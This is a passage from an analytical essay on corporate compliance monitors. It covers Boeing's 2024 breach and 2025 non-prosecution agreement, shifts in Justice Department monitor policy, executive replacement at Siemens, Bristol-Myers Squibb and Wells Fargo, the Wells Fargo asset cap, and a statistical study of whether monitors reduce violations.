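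Prosecutors had six months after the term to decide whether Boeing had kept its promises, and on 14 May 2024 they declared a breach. They did not mention the accident in their account, but they covered the same weakness in factory records. Boeing had dealt with the original offense by setting rules for communicating with regulators and training staff to be open with them, but it had not sufficiently extended its anti-fraud controls to the factories. Boeing relies on factory records when it certifies to the FAA that each plane is fit to fly.

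Between 2021 and 2023, Boeing's safety assessments warned that doing assembly steps out of order could lead it to deliver planes unfit to fly. Senior executives still prioritized moving planes through the factory over reducing out-of-order work, and compliance staff took no part in the assessments. Boeing also received hundreds of reports about "stamps", the marks mechanics and inspectors use to confirm that they have finished a job properly. It responded with training but did too little to test whether the training worked. In about April 2024, it told prosecutors about false stamps at its 787 plant in South Carolina, where the workers involved did not understand the stamping policy. Boeing let prosecutors attach these findings to its later settlement but did not agree that they were correct.

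A monitor could have found much of this by reading Boeing's internal reports and checking a sample of stamps. But many monitors in Ford and Hess's study interpreted their task narrowly. Because Boeing's original offense was a deception about software, a monitor who did the same might have examined only what the company told regulators. The breach is good evidence that self-reporting failed at Boeing, but weaker evidence that a monitor would have succeeded.

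### The rejected guilty plea

Under the Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024), Boeing would have pleaded guilty, paid another $243.6 million and served three years' probation with a monitor. Prosecutors thought Boeing needed a monitor because it had not fully introduced its anti-fraud program or tested whether the program would prevent similar misconduct.

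The selection process was to be unusually open. The department would advertise the post and choose the monitor with Boeing's feedback, and the judge would have ten days to raise concerns. The monitor would file a public summary of each annual report. Boeing could reject one of six candidates. The Washington Legal Foundation (2024), a pro-business legal group, noted that victims' families criticized even that much influence.

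Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement on 5 December 2024. In his order, posted by the Department of Justice, he noted that the monitor would report to the government instead of the court, that Boeing could block a candidate, and that the company's probation would not require it to follow the monitor's anti-fraud recommendations. He also objected to a clause under which the department would choose the monitor in keeping with its commitment to diversity and inclusion. According to ABC News' *US judge rejects Boeing's plea deal in a conspiracy case*, department lawyers said they would choose on merit, but he was not convinced they would ignore race.

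O'Connor's objection to Boeing's influence is hard to reconcile with normal practice, in which the company writes the whole list of candidates. Boeing could have struck only one of six names, which would have let it remove the candidate it feared most but not install a friendly one. O'Connor's concern about who received the reports has more support. Carnival's leaders became more cooperative after Judge Seitz questioned them in open court about the monitor's findings. Experts cited in ABC News' *The judge handling Boeing's plea deal asks Justice Department to explain* also thought Boeing's monitor could improve safety if the person was truly independent and could go directly to the judge.

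### A consultant of Boeing's own choosing

On 29 May 2025, under a new administration, the department signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. Boeing agreed to pay the same remaining fine and another $444.5 million to the victims' families. It also had to invest at least $455 million in compliance, quality and safety, as the failed plea agreement would have required. An "independent compliance consultant" replaced the monitor.

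| | Monitor proposed in 2024 | Consultant agreed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Department chooses; Boeing can strike one of six candidates | Boeing proposes one person; department approves or refuses |
| Judge's role | Ten days to raise concerns | None |
| Term | Three years | Two years |
| Who certifies the program | The monitor and Boeing's executives | Boeing's executives |
| Public reports | Yearly summary | None, unless prosecutors or the law require disclosure |
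| Boeing's legal position | Convicted and on probation | No conviction |

The consultant resembles a monitor in some ways. Boeing pays the consultant, who reports to prosecutors and must immediately tell them of any suspected crime. Boeing can refuse a recommendation but has to explain why. The more important change is that Boeing tests its own program while the consultant observes, assists and comments.

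The consultant also may not review the substance of Boeing's design, engineering or manufacturing, which the agreement leaves to the FAA. This is reasonable for engineering decisions that a compliance expert cannot judge. But a stamp is accurate only if a worker did the job. The consultant can ask how Boeing checks its stamps but has little scope to find out whether the work behind them was sound.

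The government gave three main reasons for the change. Boeing had made "meaningful improvements" to its compliance program, the FAA had watched the company more closely since January 2024, and a settlement secured money and reforms that a trial might not. To show the risk of going to trial, prosecutors noted that a jury had acquitted one of Boeing's technical pilots.

O'Connor rejected most of this reasoning in the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas. The government had told him a year earlier that Boeing could not repair its culture alone, and now it proposed to let Boeing hire "a consultant of its own choosing". He called the risk of losing at trial "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the crime. The acquitted pilot had mainly argued that he was a scapegoat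 for the company's failures, which is consistent with the case against Boeing.

He dismissed the charge anyway, on 6 November 2025. Binding precedent lets a judge overrule prosecutors' view of the public interest only if they have acted in bad faith, for example by taking a bribe, or have given no real reasons. Casady (2025) reported in *Boeing Won't Face Criminal Charges Over 737 Max Crashes* that 14 families had opposed the dismissal and more than 60 had not.

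Some of the families appealed and lost on 31 March 2026. The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had consulted the families properly, and that victims' rights law gave an appeals court no power to review whether the dismissal was wise. It would not consider the families' challenge to the 2021 agreement because Boeing's breach had already released prosecutors from it. The families had also feared that the new agreement was unenforceable because it was too late to revive the old charge. The judges disagreed, so prosecutors can still charge Boeing if it breaks its promises again. The court refused a rehearing on 22 May, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

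As with HSBC, prosecutors alone decide whether the reforms are good enough. No public source appears to give the consultant's name, hiring date or findings. The first report is due within a year of hiring, and the agreement runs until at least late May 2027.

The FAA's closer oversight is the government's best argument, since its inspectors understand aircraft and will remain after any monitor leaves. But Boeing deceived the FAA, and the agency had repeatedly taken action over missing removal records since 2019 without ending the problem. *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Boeing had paid the agency a penalty for production and safety violations on the 737. The FAA dated those violations to between September 2023 and February 2024, so the fine does not show whether Boeing has improved under the new agreement.

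### When prosecutors impose a monitor

Official policy on monitors has changed with each administration, as Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025) describes. In 2018 Brian Benczkowski, head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, told prosecutors to use monitors only where there was a "demonstrable need". In October 2021 the deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, withdrew any suggestion that monitors should be the exception. Polite's *Revised Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (2023) instructed prosecutors to presume neither for nor against a monitor, though it described its substance as much the same as that of the 2018 version.

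The biggest change came on 12 May 2025, 17 days before the Boeing agreement. Galeotti, who headed the Criminal Division, ordered a review of every existing monitorship and limited new agreements to three years in all but very rare cases. He called monitors a "heavy-handed intervention" in *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime* (Galeotti, 2025).

A companion document, Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, sets the division's current test. Prosecutors must consider:

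- whether the crime could recur in a way that significantly affects US interests;
- whether a regulator can provide enough oversight;
- how good the compliance program and culture are at the time of settlement;
- whether the company has tested its controls and can keep doing so.

The test does not clearly support sparing Boeing a monitor. A company's record of committing crimes under its regulator's supervision counts in favor of one, and Boeing's crime was defrauding its regulator. Prosecutors evidently gave more weight to the company's improvements since the breach, but they have not published evidence of those improvements.

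The Justice Department followed with a department-wide policy on 10 March 2026. According to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem will normally avoid prosecution. If aggravating facts such as widespread misconduct or a previous offense rule that out, the company still gets a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years, with no monitor. Prosecutors keep their discretion over companies that do not come forward.

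This partly matches Arlen and Kahan's theory that there is little need for a monitor where managers promptly reported the crime. But a company can qualify for leniency even if a whistleblower went to the department first, as long as the company reports within 120 days. Managers who come forward only because an employee exposed them give outsiders much weaker evidence that they can be trusted. The promise of no monitor also covers repeat offenders, whose earlier reforms may have failed.

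Stated policy has been a poor guide to practice. The law firm Gibson Dunn, which defends companies, tracks the share of agreements and published decisions not to prosecute that required either a monitor or self-reporting. Its *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) reports that this share fell from 69 percent in 2021 to 25 percent in 2022, just after Monaco had encouraged prosecutors to use monitors. It rose to 52 percent in 2024 and fell to 39 percent in 2025. Because the share includes self-reporting, it would not show a shift from monitors to self-reporting arrangements like Boeing's in 2021.

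### Monitorships that ended early

The 2025 review shortened several existing monitorships, including those at the commodity trader Glencore, the British bank NatWest and the medical waste company Stericycle (Owen 2026, *Recent Changes to Criminal Division Guidance Unlikely to Impact Antitrust Division Monitorships*). The department also ended its non-prosecution agreement with the chemical company Albemarle early. In March 2026 Owen, who works for a firm that provides monitors, cited numerous reports that prosecutors were considering the same for the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

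Galeotti wrote that companies whose agreements ended early had met their terms. His reasons for ending an agreement early included a large fall in the company's risk and a mature compliance program. Monitoring a company that has already reformed wastes money, and the chance of early release gives companies a reason to reform faster. PG&E's five-year probation offered no such reward. But early release also removes the last follow-up reviews, which could catch fading reforms. The department could reduce this risk by publishing the monitor's opinion whenever it ends a monitorship early.

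Monitors remain common in civil antitrust settlements, where there is usually no regulator that stays on to check compliance. Owen counted ten such settlements between May 2025 and March 2026, of which six let the department appoint a monitor under certain conditions. They include settlements with RealPage and two other companies over the same alleged conduct.

### Who pays and who chooses

Companies complain that they pay for monitors but cannot control the costs. A company that objects to a bill risks looking uncooperative to the prosecutors who will decide its fate, and those prosecutors have little reason to save the company's money. A former head of the department's fraud section, who also sat on its committee for choosing monitors, writes in a Morgan Lewis article that some people called the result a "blank check". Monitoring also takes up the time of managers and staff.

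Under Galeotti's rules, every new agreement in his division must cap the monitor's hourly rates, and the monitor must submit a budget for the whole job with the first work plan. Prosecutors approve an updated estimate before each phase, and the monitor cannot collect more than the approved amount without their written consent. The costs must be in proportion to the crime and to the company's profits and size. The company, monitor and prosecutors must also meet at least twice a year, partly to prevent the monitor from overreaching.

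Budget control can also weaken a monitor, as Carnival's attempts to cut ship visits showed. Galeotti gives prosecutors the final decision on the budget, which is better than leaving it to the company. But this will protect the monitor's work only if prosecutors refuse cuts as readily as increases.

Companies also object to "scope creep", when a monitor moves into subjects that have little to do with the original offense. Their concern is reasonable, because the company agreed to a particular mandate and a monitor without fixed limits can interfere in ordinary business decisions. Galeotti requires prosecutors to tailor each mandate to the risk that the same crime will recur. But a narrow mandate can miss the next failure, as happened at PG&E, where the monitor's original mandate left out the power lines. At Boeing, a mandate tailored to the original deception would have covered the area the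 company did repair but not the factory records behind the breach.

Critics worry more about capture, meaning that a monitor comes to serve the company's interests. The company nominates the candidates and pays the monitor. The two-year ban on hiring the monitor afterward prevents the most obvious reward. But the company's defense lawyers may also nominate monitors for other clients, so a monitor known for harsh reports could lose future work without any company breaking the ban.

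A monitor nominated by the company can still be strict, as Solow was at Carnival and Thompson was at Volkswagen. But both men knew that outsiders would read some of their reports, which may have helped keep them independent. Monitors who report only in secret face less of this pressure, and outsiders cannot check how many were too lenient.

Letting prosecutors alone choose the monitor would bring back the risk of favoritism that the Zimmer appointment exposed. The 2024 plan for Boeing partly addressed both concerns, because anyone qualified could apply, the company could remove only one candidate, and a judge could question the choice before it became final.

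## Replacing a company's leaders

A monitor usually has to rely on a company's managers to carry out reforms, so enforcers sometimes try to replace those managers instead. Arlen and Kahan's theory also suggests a case for replacement. If a company needs a monitor because its managers gain from weak policing, new managers might solve the problem and would remain after the monitor left.

### How leaders come to leave

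Prosecutors can require a company to change its leadership as a condition of a settlement. Gallo and colleagues examined 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that listed companies signed between 2001 and 2019, and found that 51 percent required changes to the board of directors.

A monitor can also recommend a dismissal. The board still makes the decision, but it will hesitate to refuse while prosecutors can revive the charges. Bristol-Myers Squibb's agreement with prosecutors let the monitor require the company to take any step he thought necessary to comply with the agreement.

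Bank regulators have more direct power. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had authority to replace senior officers and directors at Wells Fargo's main bank. Before the OCC announced an order against the bank in April 2018, Wells Fargo's leaders urged the agency to remove references to this authority from the order and the press release. This account comes from *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee that the committee did not adopt.

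Boards can also act before a settlement, in the hope of leniency.

### Siemens and Bristol-Myers Squibb

Munich prosecutors raided Siemens's offices in November 2006. When the company settled two years later, none of the eleven members of its April 2006 managing board still worked there, according to Siemens (2008). Peter Löscher, who took over in July 2007, was the first chief executive Siemens had hired from outside. The company also replaced its general counsel and its heads of compliance and audit. The Justice Department recommended a reduced sentence because of the company's cooperation and reforms, though how much the departures contributed is unknown.

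Dismissing leaders can drive away the people who know how the misconduct worked. Siemens removed its top managers but partly avoided this problem by offering their subordinates an amnesty in October 2007. Employees who cooperated fully with its investigators would keep their jobs and face no claims for damages. The offer excluded senior managers, who could seek individual leniency from April 2008. More than 171 people applied under the two programs, and some corrected lies they had told investigators earlier.

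In 2006 Bristol-Myers negotiated with a maker of generic drugs to end a lawsuit over the patent for Plavix, a blood thinner, and made false statements to the Federal Trade Commission about the proposed deal. On 11 September the company's monitor, Frederick Lacey, recommended that the board dismiss the chief executive, Peter Dolan, and the general counsel. The directors dismissed both the next day, according to the Pink Sheet's *Bristol Director Cornelius Will Serve As Interim CEO* (2006). The interim successor, James Cornelius, had been on the board since January 2005, as Smith (2006) reported in *Bristol CEO Dolan gets fired*.

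Bristol-Myers later pleaded guilty to making the false statements and agreed to a $1 million fine. The offense broke its deferred prosecution agreement, so Chris Christie, the prosecutor, could have pursued the original fraud charge. Instead he wrote to the company in May 2007 that the board had "cured that breach" by dismissing the executives and taking other steps to prevent a repeat. Lacey described the letter in his final report, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2013) posted online.

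A board has a strong reason to dismiss its chief executive if doing so can save the company from prosecution. But a prosecutor who accepts the dismissal as a sufficient remedy may learn little about the rest of the business. The $515 million settlement over drug marketing and pricing came four months after Christie's letter, though it does not show whether that misconduct continued after Dolan left.

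### New directors at Wells Fargo

In 2016 the public learned that Wells Fargo had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The bank elected six independent directors the following year, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Fed Bans Wells Fargo From Growing After Repeat Scandals* (2018). On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises the bank's parent company, announced that three directors would leave by April and a fourth by the end of the year. The Fed also wrote to every director about the board's failings, according to its *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), and criticized the former chief executive, John Stumpf, and a former lead director in separate letters. The Fed's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) did not itself remove anyone, and three of the four departing directors planned to retire.

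The changes did not quickly produce acceptable reforms. In April 2018 the bank submitted plans that Fed staff found too incomplete to evaluate. It sent revised plans in October, and the Fed rejected those too. The board nevertheless awarded the chief executive, Timothy Sloan, $18.4 million for 2018, including a $2 million bonus. He announced his departure in March 2019.

Elizabeth Duke and James Quigley stayed on as directors. Duke chaired the parent company's board, and Quigley chaired the bank's. In November 2017, Duke asked a consumer regulator why it was writing to her instead of to a department manager. According to Courthouse News, both directors resigned in March 2020, days after the Democratic staff published their report.

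Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee put more blame on Wells Fargo's structure. The bank deferred to the heads of its separate business lines, who were free to "run it like you own it". The Fed had found that weak risk management kept reports of serious failures from reaching the board. New directors who depend on the same business lines for information may know no more than the people they replaced.

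### What new leaders can change

The simplest argument for replacing leaders is that they chose the misconduct or let it continue. Munich prosecutors concluded that Siemens's managing board raised its business targets every year without making clear that staff should give up orders they could win only through bribery. Employees who handled illegal payments faced no obvious consequences, so they assumed the board supported them. Dismissing senior people gives other employees reason to believe that the rules now apply. New leaders also have fewer past decisions to defend, so it is easier for them to examine old files. Pressure can also change leaders who keep their jobs, as it seems to have done at Carnival after a judge called its executives to court.

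The main objection to replacing leaders is that the managers below them often stay, with the same targets and habits. Siemens acknowledged that secret accounts, cash safes and sham consultants appeared to have been "handed down from one generation of managers to the next". The managing board's membership changed between 1999 and 2006, but the bribery continued. Even after Löscher arrived, two senior compliance officers exempted most of the Chinese import/export companies from the main anti-bribery check. The objection also applies to an AI-run firm that replaces its model but keeps the old targets.

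Dismissing a leader can give a board someone to blame and an excuse to stop looking for the causes of the misconduct. Frequent departures can also slow reforms that take years. Some of the Wells Fargo executives who led the work the Fed demanded left before it was finished, according to *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* (Levitt, 2025).

PG&E changed chief executives and its board while on probation, but the fires continued. The new leaders inherited a backlog of tree clearance and repairs, though they could decide which work came first. PG&E moved most of its enhanced tree clearance to the riskiest lines after the monitor complained and a new chief risk officer took charge. A new executive can evidently redirect work within a year, but catching up on neglected work takes much longer.

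Statistical evidence on replacing leaders is indirect. Gallo and colleagues used a mediation analysis to test whether monitors reduced violations by changing the board or by bringing closer oversight from senior managers. They found no sign that monitors reduced violations in either way. The test concerned how monitors work, and many companies without monitors also had to change their boards, so the result does not show that board changes are useless. The study did not examine changes of chief executive.

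A direct test would compare later violations at companies that replaced their chief executive after misconduct with those at similar companies that did not. Boards are more likely to dismiss a chief executive after a severe scandal, so a simple comparison could make replacement look harmful. New leaders may also uncover old offenses, which would add to the violations counted during their tenure, so researchers would need to date each violation by when it happened rather than when an authority punished it.

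### Why a cap on growth may work better

The Fed's 2018 order also stopped Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The Fed applied this asset cap to the bank's average assets over two successive quarters. If the bank averaged $1.93 trillion in one quarter, it could average $1.97 trillion in the next. It could still accept deposits and make loans within the limit. To end the cap, Wells Fargo had to write reform plans that the Fed accepted, carry them out and complete an outside review to the Fed's satisfaction.

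Levitt reported an estimate that the cap had cost Wells Fargo more than $36 billion in profits by February 2025, assuming the bank would otherwise have grown in line with its major rivals. That is about $14 million a day over seven years, and twelve times the roughly $3 billion in fines that other federal agencies imposed on the bank in 2018. *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* reported that other large US banks increased their assets by between 18.5 and 141.8 percent between late 2017 and early 2025.

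Unlike a fine, a cap costs a bank more the longer it delays reform, as did the limits on Standard Chartered's New York branch. It also affects managers more directly than a fine, which shareholders pay. The Fed thought Wells Fargo had put growth ahead of managing its risks, so the cap limited the growth its managers had been pursuing. The cap had no expiry date they could wait for, and it stayed in place under Sloan, his interim successor and Charles Scharf, who became chief executive in late 2019.

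The threat to keep a cap in place is also more credible than a threat to exclude a drug maker or close ports to a cruise line, because the bank's existing customers can stay. The cap did hurt some people outside the bank. During the pandemic, Wells Fargo said it could arrange only $10 billion of emergency small-business loans before reaching the limit, and the Fed then relaxed the cap for those loans.

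But the cap did not make the bank's leaders fix the right problems. Executives expected it to be lifted within about a year, and their haste affected the reforms. In June 2018 Sloan told fellow directors that his team could resubmit its plans on time but should ask for an extension anyway. He argued that this would let the incoming chief risk officer, Amanda Norton, review the plans, making her less likely to recommend fundamental changes, and would help persuade the Fed that the bank cared most about getting the reforms right. Duke and Quigley agreed with his reasoning, according to emails obtained by the House Financial Services Committee.

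In January 2019 Fed staff noted that the bank's leaders were still planning the reforms around getting the cap lifted by the end of the year. That April, Norton warned colleagues of reports that staff were cutting corners on one of the required repairs. The cap put pressure on the bank, but superficial reforms might have been enough to get it lifted if the Fed had accepted the early plans.

Scharf hired thousands of people to strengthen oversight of risks and controls. Employees mapped the bank's processes to find weaknesses, and the executive responsible for each repair had to defend it before a panel. The panel scored the work from 1 to 100, and a low score meant redoing some of it. Scharf worked under the cap from his first day, so his effect cannot be separated from the cap's. In *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2025) credited management,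 the board and strict supervision. Most plausibly, the cap made thorough reform worth the expense, and the bank still needed a chief executive willing to do it.

An earlier, narrower Fed restriction had worked much faster. In 2016 Wells Fargo twice failed a review of its "living will", a plan for winding down a bank in an emergency. The Fed barred it from making certain acquisitions and setting up international units, and within months the bank submitted a version that regulators approved. But the bank had only one plan to fix in that case, whereas the 2018 order required it to check thousands of processes.

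Karen Petrou, a financial consultant quoted in Campbell's *Wells shed its asset cap — but it isn’t clear why*, argued that supervisors should have increased the penalty if the bank kept failing to comply. The order allowed further restrictions if progress was too slow. Tightening the cap on a published schedule might have corrected the executives' early belief that the cap would soon end.

A growth cap suits a bank because a bank's size is easy to measure and closely tied to its profits. It would make little sense for a utility such as PG&E, which has to serve the homes in its territory. Judge Alsup tried a related idea by barring PG&E from paying dividends until it complied with the tree rules. But PG&E could not clear the backlog quickly, even with a strong financial incentive.

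The Fed lifted the cap on 3 June 2025 but kept the rest of the order in force (Federal Reserve, 2025). Two senior Democrats in Congress, Maxine Waters and Elizabeth Warren, objected in a letter published by the House Financial Services Committee Democrats. They cited later violations, including a failure to act in the best interest of investment clients that led to a $35 million fine. The remaining requirements ended on 5 March 2026, after a second outside review (Federal Reserve, 2026). By early December 2026, the bank had been free of the order for only nine months, too short to show whether its reforms will last.

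## How often reforms last: the cases compared and the statistical studies

Public evidence does not show that misconduct at any of the ten companies below fell and then stayed low without outside oversight. This doesn't mean that all ten reforms failed, because most of these companies have no published measurement of later misconduct, and at some the oversight ended only recently or continues in another form.

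| Company | Who imposed oversight | Term | What overseers mainly measured | Breaches or new harm during the term | Record afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol-Myers Squibb | Prosecutors (DPA) | 2005–2007 | Compliance program | False statements to a regulator | $515 million settlement within months, partly over conduct during the term |
| Siemens | Prosecutors (guilty plea) | 2008–2012 | 152 recommendations, all adopted | No breach declared; evidence in Chinese courts of bribery | Reporting system still in place in 2025 |
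| HSBC | Prosecutors (DPA) | 2012–2017 | Money-laundering controls | No breach declared, despite the monitor's criticism | New DPA five weeks later, over older conduct |
| Standard Chartered | New York regulator and prosecutors | From 2012, with repeated extensions | Whether software caught suspicious payments | Faulty software; illegal payments until 2014 | No public measurement apparent |
| Carnival | Judge (probation) | 2017–2022 | Audit findings and staff surveys | Two admitted breaches of probation | Excess pollution in Alaska; data withheld from inspectors |
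| PG&E | Judge (probation) | 2017–2022 | Pipeline tests, missed trees, fires | At least 31 wildfires | State safety monitor through 2027 |
| Volkswagen | Prosecutors (guilty plea) and civil decrees | 2017–2020 | Required steps and program design | Two minor violations | Second outside auditor at first; high scores in its own surveys |
| Wells Fargo | Federal Reserve (order with growth cap) | 2018–2026 | Reform plans and outside reviews | Rejected plans; other violations | Only nine months so far |
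| Ericsson | Prosecutors (DPA, then guilty plea) | 2020–2024 | Anti-corruption program | Withheld evidence | No public measurement apparent |
| Boeing | Prosecutors (DPA, no monitor) | 2021–2024 | Boeing's reports on itself | Breach declared in 2024 | New agreement until at least 2027 |

### How the cases differ

The number of known breaches depends heavily on how much the public could see. Carnival has one of the worst records in the table partly because Judge Seitz published the monitor's reports and questioned executives in open court. HSBC has no declared breach, although its monitor's team sent prosecutors a long list of failings. Ranking the ten cases by breaches would therefore make open supervision look less effective than secret supervision.

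What the overseers measured also matters. The monitors at PG&E and Standard Chartered ran tests that could have shown failure even if the companies had completed every task on their lists, but Siemens's count of completed recommendations would have been the same whether or not bribery had fallen.

The authorities also responded differently to slow progress. New York's regulator increased the pressure on Standard Chartered, as did the Federal Reserve on Wells Fargo and Judge Seitz on Carnival, but prosecutors let HSBC's agreement expire. Four cases are too few to prove that pressure works.

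### Comparing companies with and without monitors

Famous cases are a poor guide to the average monitorship because monitorships that succeed quietly get little press coverage. Gallo and colleagues studied a much larger group of 193 agreements from 2001 to 2019, 59 of which required a monitor. Their sample excluded guilty pleas, so it does not cover the monitorships at Siemens, Volkswagen, Carnival or PG&E.

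The researchers counted violations with Violation Tracker, a database of penalties from 47 federal agencies that the nonprofit Good Jobs First maintains. They then compared the change in violations at companies with a monitor to the change at companies without one, a method called difference-in-differences.

Suppose one group of companies averages 20 violations a year before getting monitors, and a second group, which does not get them, averages 10. During the agreements, the first group falls to 12 and the second to 8. The second group fell to 80 percent of its old level without monitors, so only part of the first group's drop can be attributed to monitoring. The same proportional drop would have left the first group with 16 violations. It had 12, so the estimated effect of monitoring is a 25 percent reduction. If the two groups later average 18 and 9, both are at 90 percent of their old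 level and the effect has disappeared.

The method assumes that, without monitors, both groups would have changed in the same proportion. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether the groups were following similar trends beforehand. Gallo and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' trends in the years before the agreements.

They found that companies with monitors had 18 to 25 percent fewer violations than the others while the monitor was in place. The study measured the number of violations, although a summary by Chicago Booth, the business school where Tomy works, describes the result as a drop in the likelihood of illegal conduct. After the monitor left, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that violations had returned to their earlier level.

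They also put the reduction at 8 to 12 violations per company. That figure can mislead because it comes from applying the percentages to an average of 46 violations, which companies accumulated over the twenty years from 2000 to 2019. The average monitorship lasted 31 months. At the average rate of about 2.3 violations a year, a company would have had about six in that time, so the reduction is closer to one or two per monitorship.

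The evidence that the effect vanished is also weaker than the headline suggests. In the simplest version of the analysis, there were an estimated 9 percent or so fewer violations after the monitor left. The published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from 26 percent fewer to 12 percent more. The same version gives an interval from 37 percent fewer to 6 percent fewer for the monitor's term, so the two ranges overlap considerably. The study therefore provides no good evidence that the benefit lasts, but it doesn't rule out that a good part of it does.

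### Why monitored companies might have improved anyway

Prosecutors do not assign monitors at random. In the sample, a company that disclosed its own misconduct was about 18 to 22 percentage points less likely to get one, while companies with larger penalties and fewer independent directors were more likely to get one. This pattern partly matches Arlen and Kahan's advice.

Prosecutors also demanded other reforms more often in the agreements with monitors. They required board changes in 78 percent of these agreements, compared with 40 percent of the others, and a new or better compliance program in 97 percent, compared with 75 percent. Those demands, rather than the monitors, might have reduced violations.

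Gallo and colleagues tried to deal with this by matching, which means comparing companies that resemble each other in everything relevant except the monitor. They did it in three ways:

- They sorted companies into groups with similar size, penalties, board independence, disclosure and required board changes, then compared companies within each group. This gave a reduction of 23 to 25 percent.
- They gave some companies more weight than others, so that the weighted averages of the two groups agreed. This gave 25 to 32 percent.
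- They used software to compare the wording of the settlements, leaving out the passages about monitors, and paired companies with similar obligations. The reduction was about 18 or 19 percent, and the evidence was only marginally significant.

These results make it unlikely that the terms of the settlements explain the whole reduction. But matching accounts only for differences that researchers can observe, and a prosecutor who has spent two years investigating a company knows things about its managers that no database contains. The researchers calculated that unobserved differences would need to matter at least twice as much as the observed ones to eliminate the effect. That is reassuring if the observed differences include most of what matters, but that is hard to judge from outside.

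In the first of the three matched comparisons, companies that later got a monitor already had about 17 percent fewer violations than the others in the years between the original misconduct and the settlement. This difference is borderline statistically significant. If it is real, much of the improvement began before the monitor arrived, perhaps because the investigation had frightened the companies. The second comparison shows no such early drop.

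The researchers also argue that assignment was partly arbitrary, because the use of monitors varied with the administration in office. A stronger test could use this variation to compare similar companies that settled shortly before and after a change in policy, such as the 2018 memorandum discouraging monitors. There may be too few settlements in any one year to make that work.

### What recorded violations leave out

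If a monitor improves detection, recorded violations can rise while misconduct falls, and the study would then understate the monitor's benefit. It could overstate the benefit if other agencies leave a company alone because they know a monitor is there, since fewer violations would then be recorded.

To test whether violations fell only because inspections did, Gallo and colleagues counted inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency and found no significant drop at companies with monitors. But among companies that the agency had ever inspected, they estimated 23 percent fewer inspections during the monitor's term, about the same size as the fall in violations. That estimate is too imprecise to show whether inspections fell. After monitors left, estimated inspections were still about 20 percent below normal, yet violations seem to have risen again. Fewer inspections would not explain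 that rise, which favors the researchers' conclusion.

They also found that companies with and without monitors were about equally likely to face parallel lawsuits or regulatory action. Those proceedings concerned the original misconduct, so the finding is weak evidence of how closely agencies watched the companies later.

A bigger problem is the mix of violations the study counted. Employment violations, such as breaches of workplace safety and wage rules, made up 37 percent of the total, and environmental violations another 25 percent. Violations of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act made up about 2 percent, although 27 of the 59 monitors were part of agreements over that law. When the researchers removed violations of the same type as the original offense, the results barely changed. The measured benefit therefore comes mostly from offenses the monitor was not there to prevent. A monitor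 may make the whole company more careful, but the study does not show whether monitors prevent another bribery scheme, which is their official purpose.

The timing of penalties adds more uncertainty, because a company can pay a penalty during the monitor's term for older conduct, or break the law during the term and pay only after the monitor has left. This matters less for safety citations, which usually follow an inspection fairly quickly, than for bribery and fraud.

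### Ethics language in earnings calls

Gallo and colleagues also looked for a change in company culture. They measured how often executives used words related to ethics and compliance in listed companies' regular calls with financial analysts about results. They used the question-and-answer part of the calls because executives script it less. To build the list of words, they started with "ethics", "compliance" and their variants, then trained software to find other words that appeared in similar contexts.

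This language was 24 to 28 percent more common while a monitor was in place. The researchers reported that the improvement did not last. A fairer reading is that the study doesn't show whether it lasted, because the estimates for the period after the monitor left are slightly higher than those for the monitor's term but too imprecise to be statistically significant.

Talk about compliance is weak evidence of a company's culture, because analysts are likely to ask about the monitor and executives know that prosecutors may be listening. Carnival's leaders apologized to a judge well before its staff surveys showed much trust.

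The researchers concluded that monitors reduce violations by changing this ethics language or the commitment behind it. The evidence for this is weak because the result is only marginally significant and the published estimate is positive, which taken literally would link the change in language to more violations.

About a quarter of the 57 monitors the researchers could identify had served as a monitor before. Companies with an experienced monitor kept more of the ethics language afterward, and so did companies with longer monitorships. Neither experience nor a longer term had a significant effect on violations, but with so few companies, the test could easily have missed one. These findings justify studying the choice of monitor and the length of the term more closely, but they do not by themselves justify longer monitorships.

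### What monitors cost

Companies seldom publish what they pay for monitors. Gallo and colleagues used press reports, legal websites and conversations with lawyers to estimate that a monitorship costs $30 million to $50 million in total on average, including the monitor's team. That is about 2 percent of the sampled companies' average net income. One monitorship reportedly cost $130 million.

The monitor's own fees make up less than half of this. At $1,500 to $2,000 an hour, a monitor working full time for 31 months would earn about $8 million to $10.7 million. Most of the rest goes to lawyers, forensic accountants and consultants. The estimate leaves out the time of the company's own managers and staff.

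If a monitorship leads to one or two fewer recorded violations, it costs roughly $15 million to $50 million per violation avoided. That would be far too much to pay to prevent a routine safety citation, but little compared with the $1.6 billion in penalties that Siemens paid for its scheme. The study cannot show which kind of violation monitors prevent. It found that the average penalty per violation was no lower after a monitorship, so there is no sign that later offenses were less serious.

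Monitors may also reduce innovation. After they left, companies applied for fewer patents than comparable companies that had not had monitors. The researchers report a difference of 43 patents, but their method implies 43 percent. The patents' estimated value, based on how share prices reacted to them, was 56 percent lower. Spending on research and development was slightly lower during the monitor's term.

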